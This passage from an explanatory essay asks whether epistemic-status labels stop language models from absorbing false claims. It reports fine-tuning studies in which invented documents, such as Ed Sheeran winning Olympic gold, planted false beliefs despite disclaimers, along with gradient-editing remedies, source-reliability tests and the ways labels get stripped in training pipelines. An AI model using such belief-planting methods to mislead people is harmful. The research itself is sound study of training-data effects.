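Penman (2026) obtained similar results with Qwen3-8B in *Epistemic Goggles* and tested a remedy. Some of the training documents began and ended with emphatic notes that their contents were untrue. Models trained on these documents identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

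Penman's remedy was to edit the gradient instead of the text. A set of small networks, which Penman calls Goggles, uses signals inside the model to correct each training step. To train the networks, Penman repeatedly fine-tuned the model on invented documents and compared its answers with those of a copy that had been told the documents were fictional. The networks learned corrections that brought the two sets of answers closer. Penman then froze the networks and used them during training on new documents without notes. Models trained this way identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time.

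The table shows the share of answers that treated the claims as false.

| Invented subject | Documents without notes | Documents with notes | Edited gradient, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| A dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 people and things from various fields | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The notes helped only in the last row, and only slightly. The edited gradient averaged 88% in this table. A second version, which taught the model to attribute the claims to a safety test, averaged 95%. The headline figure of 91% lies between these two averages.

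Penman also trained the model on the documents together with answers from the copy that treated them as fictional. This worked at least as well on the two subjects tested, at 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to treat a claim as doubtful, if some of the training text depends on the claim being doubtful. The questions in the first phase of the random-tag experiment were text of this kind. A forum post with a label at the top and no later discussion of whether it was right includes no such text.

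If a note calling a document entirely untrue barely works, labeling it "speculative" seems unlikely to work better. But fine-tuning on invented claims differs from pretraining in ways that could matter. All the documents about Sheeran's victory made the same claim, whereas a pretraining corpus would also include thousands of accurate reports of who won the race. Those reports would count against the claim wherever it appeared without a label. No such reports would count against the claims about the invented dentist, because nobody else had written about him.

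Slocum and colleagues also typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to get the model to accept a false claim. A claim that appears in only one speculative post may have almost no effect on the model, with or without a label.

The scoring in Penman's study is also too coarse to detect a modest effect, because it sorts answers mainly by whether they accept or reject the claim. If a label lowered a model's confidence from 95% to 70%, the model would probably still answer as though the claim were true, and the scoring would show no change.

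### Weighing sources while reading

A model might fail to use labels in training but still use them when the document is in its prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and each had a matching web address. For instance, an agency's budget might be $11 billion in an encyclopedia entry and $9.5 billion in a short story.

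In the first task, the only document that answered the question came from an untrustworthy source. The prompt told the model to ignore such sources and to admit when it didn't know. Every model gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. The models could tell the sources apart, since they did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. They could also rank the sources correctly when asked.

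Models that reasoned before answering did better on all three of the test's tasks, apparently because they could write down a judgement of each source and then act on it. Larger models within a family did not consistently do better than smaller ones. The models tested, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind current ones, so the error rates are probably out of date.

The test is also harder than reading an epistemic-status label, because the model had to infer from an address and a style that a source was unreliable, whereas a label states the author's doubt outright. Penman notes that models easily follow an emphatic warning in the prompt. During pretraining, however, they only predict the next token and can't reason about whether a source is reliable.

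### How labels get lost

Some labels may be lost before training, when developers extract the text of web pages and filter out boilerplate such as menus. If an author types "Epistemic status: speculative" as the first line of a post, it will probably survive because it looks like any other sentence. A confidence tag in a page header, like those on Gwern's site, is more likely to be removed because it sits beside dates and other page details. This is an inference from how such filters work. Comparing a sample of posts with their extracted text in an open corpus would show how often labels are lost.

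Splitting long posts, mentioned earlier, separates text from its label in a more predictable way. Fan and colleagues trained their model on sequences of 4,096 tokens and split longer documents across several sequences. A 10,000-token post with a label at the top would become three pieces, and only the first would include the label, leaving 59% of the post without it. Part of a short post can also lose its label if the post starts near the end of one sequence and continues in the next.

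The metadata studies avoided this problem. Fan and colleagues attached the metadata to every piece of a long document. Gao and colleagues started each sequence with a new document, which meant discarding some text. Their results therefore come from labels that stayed with the text, whereas labels that writers put in their own posts often get separated from it. Longer sequences make the problem rarer. Developers could also copy each label onto every piece of its post, but they would first have to find the labels, which is difficult when writers phrase them in their own words.
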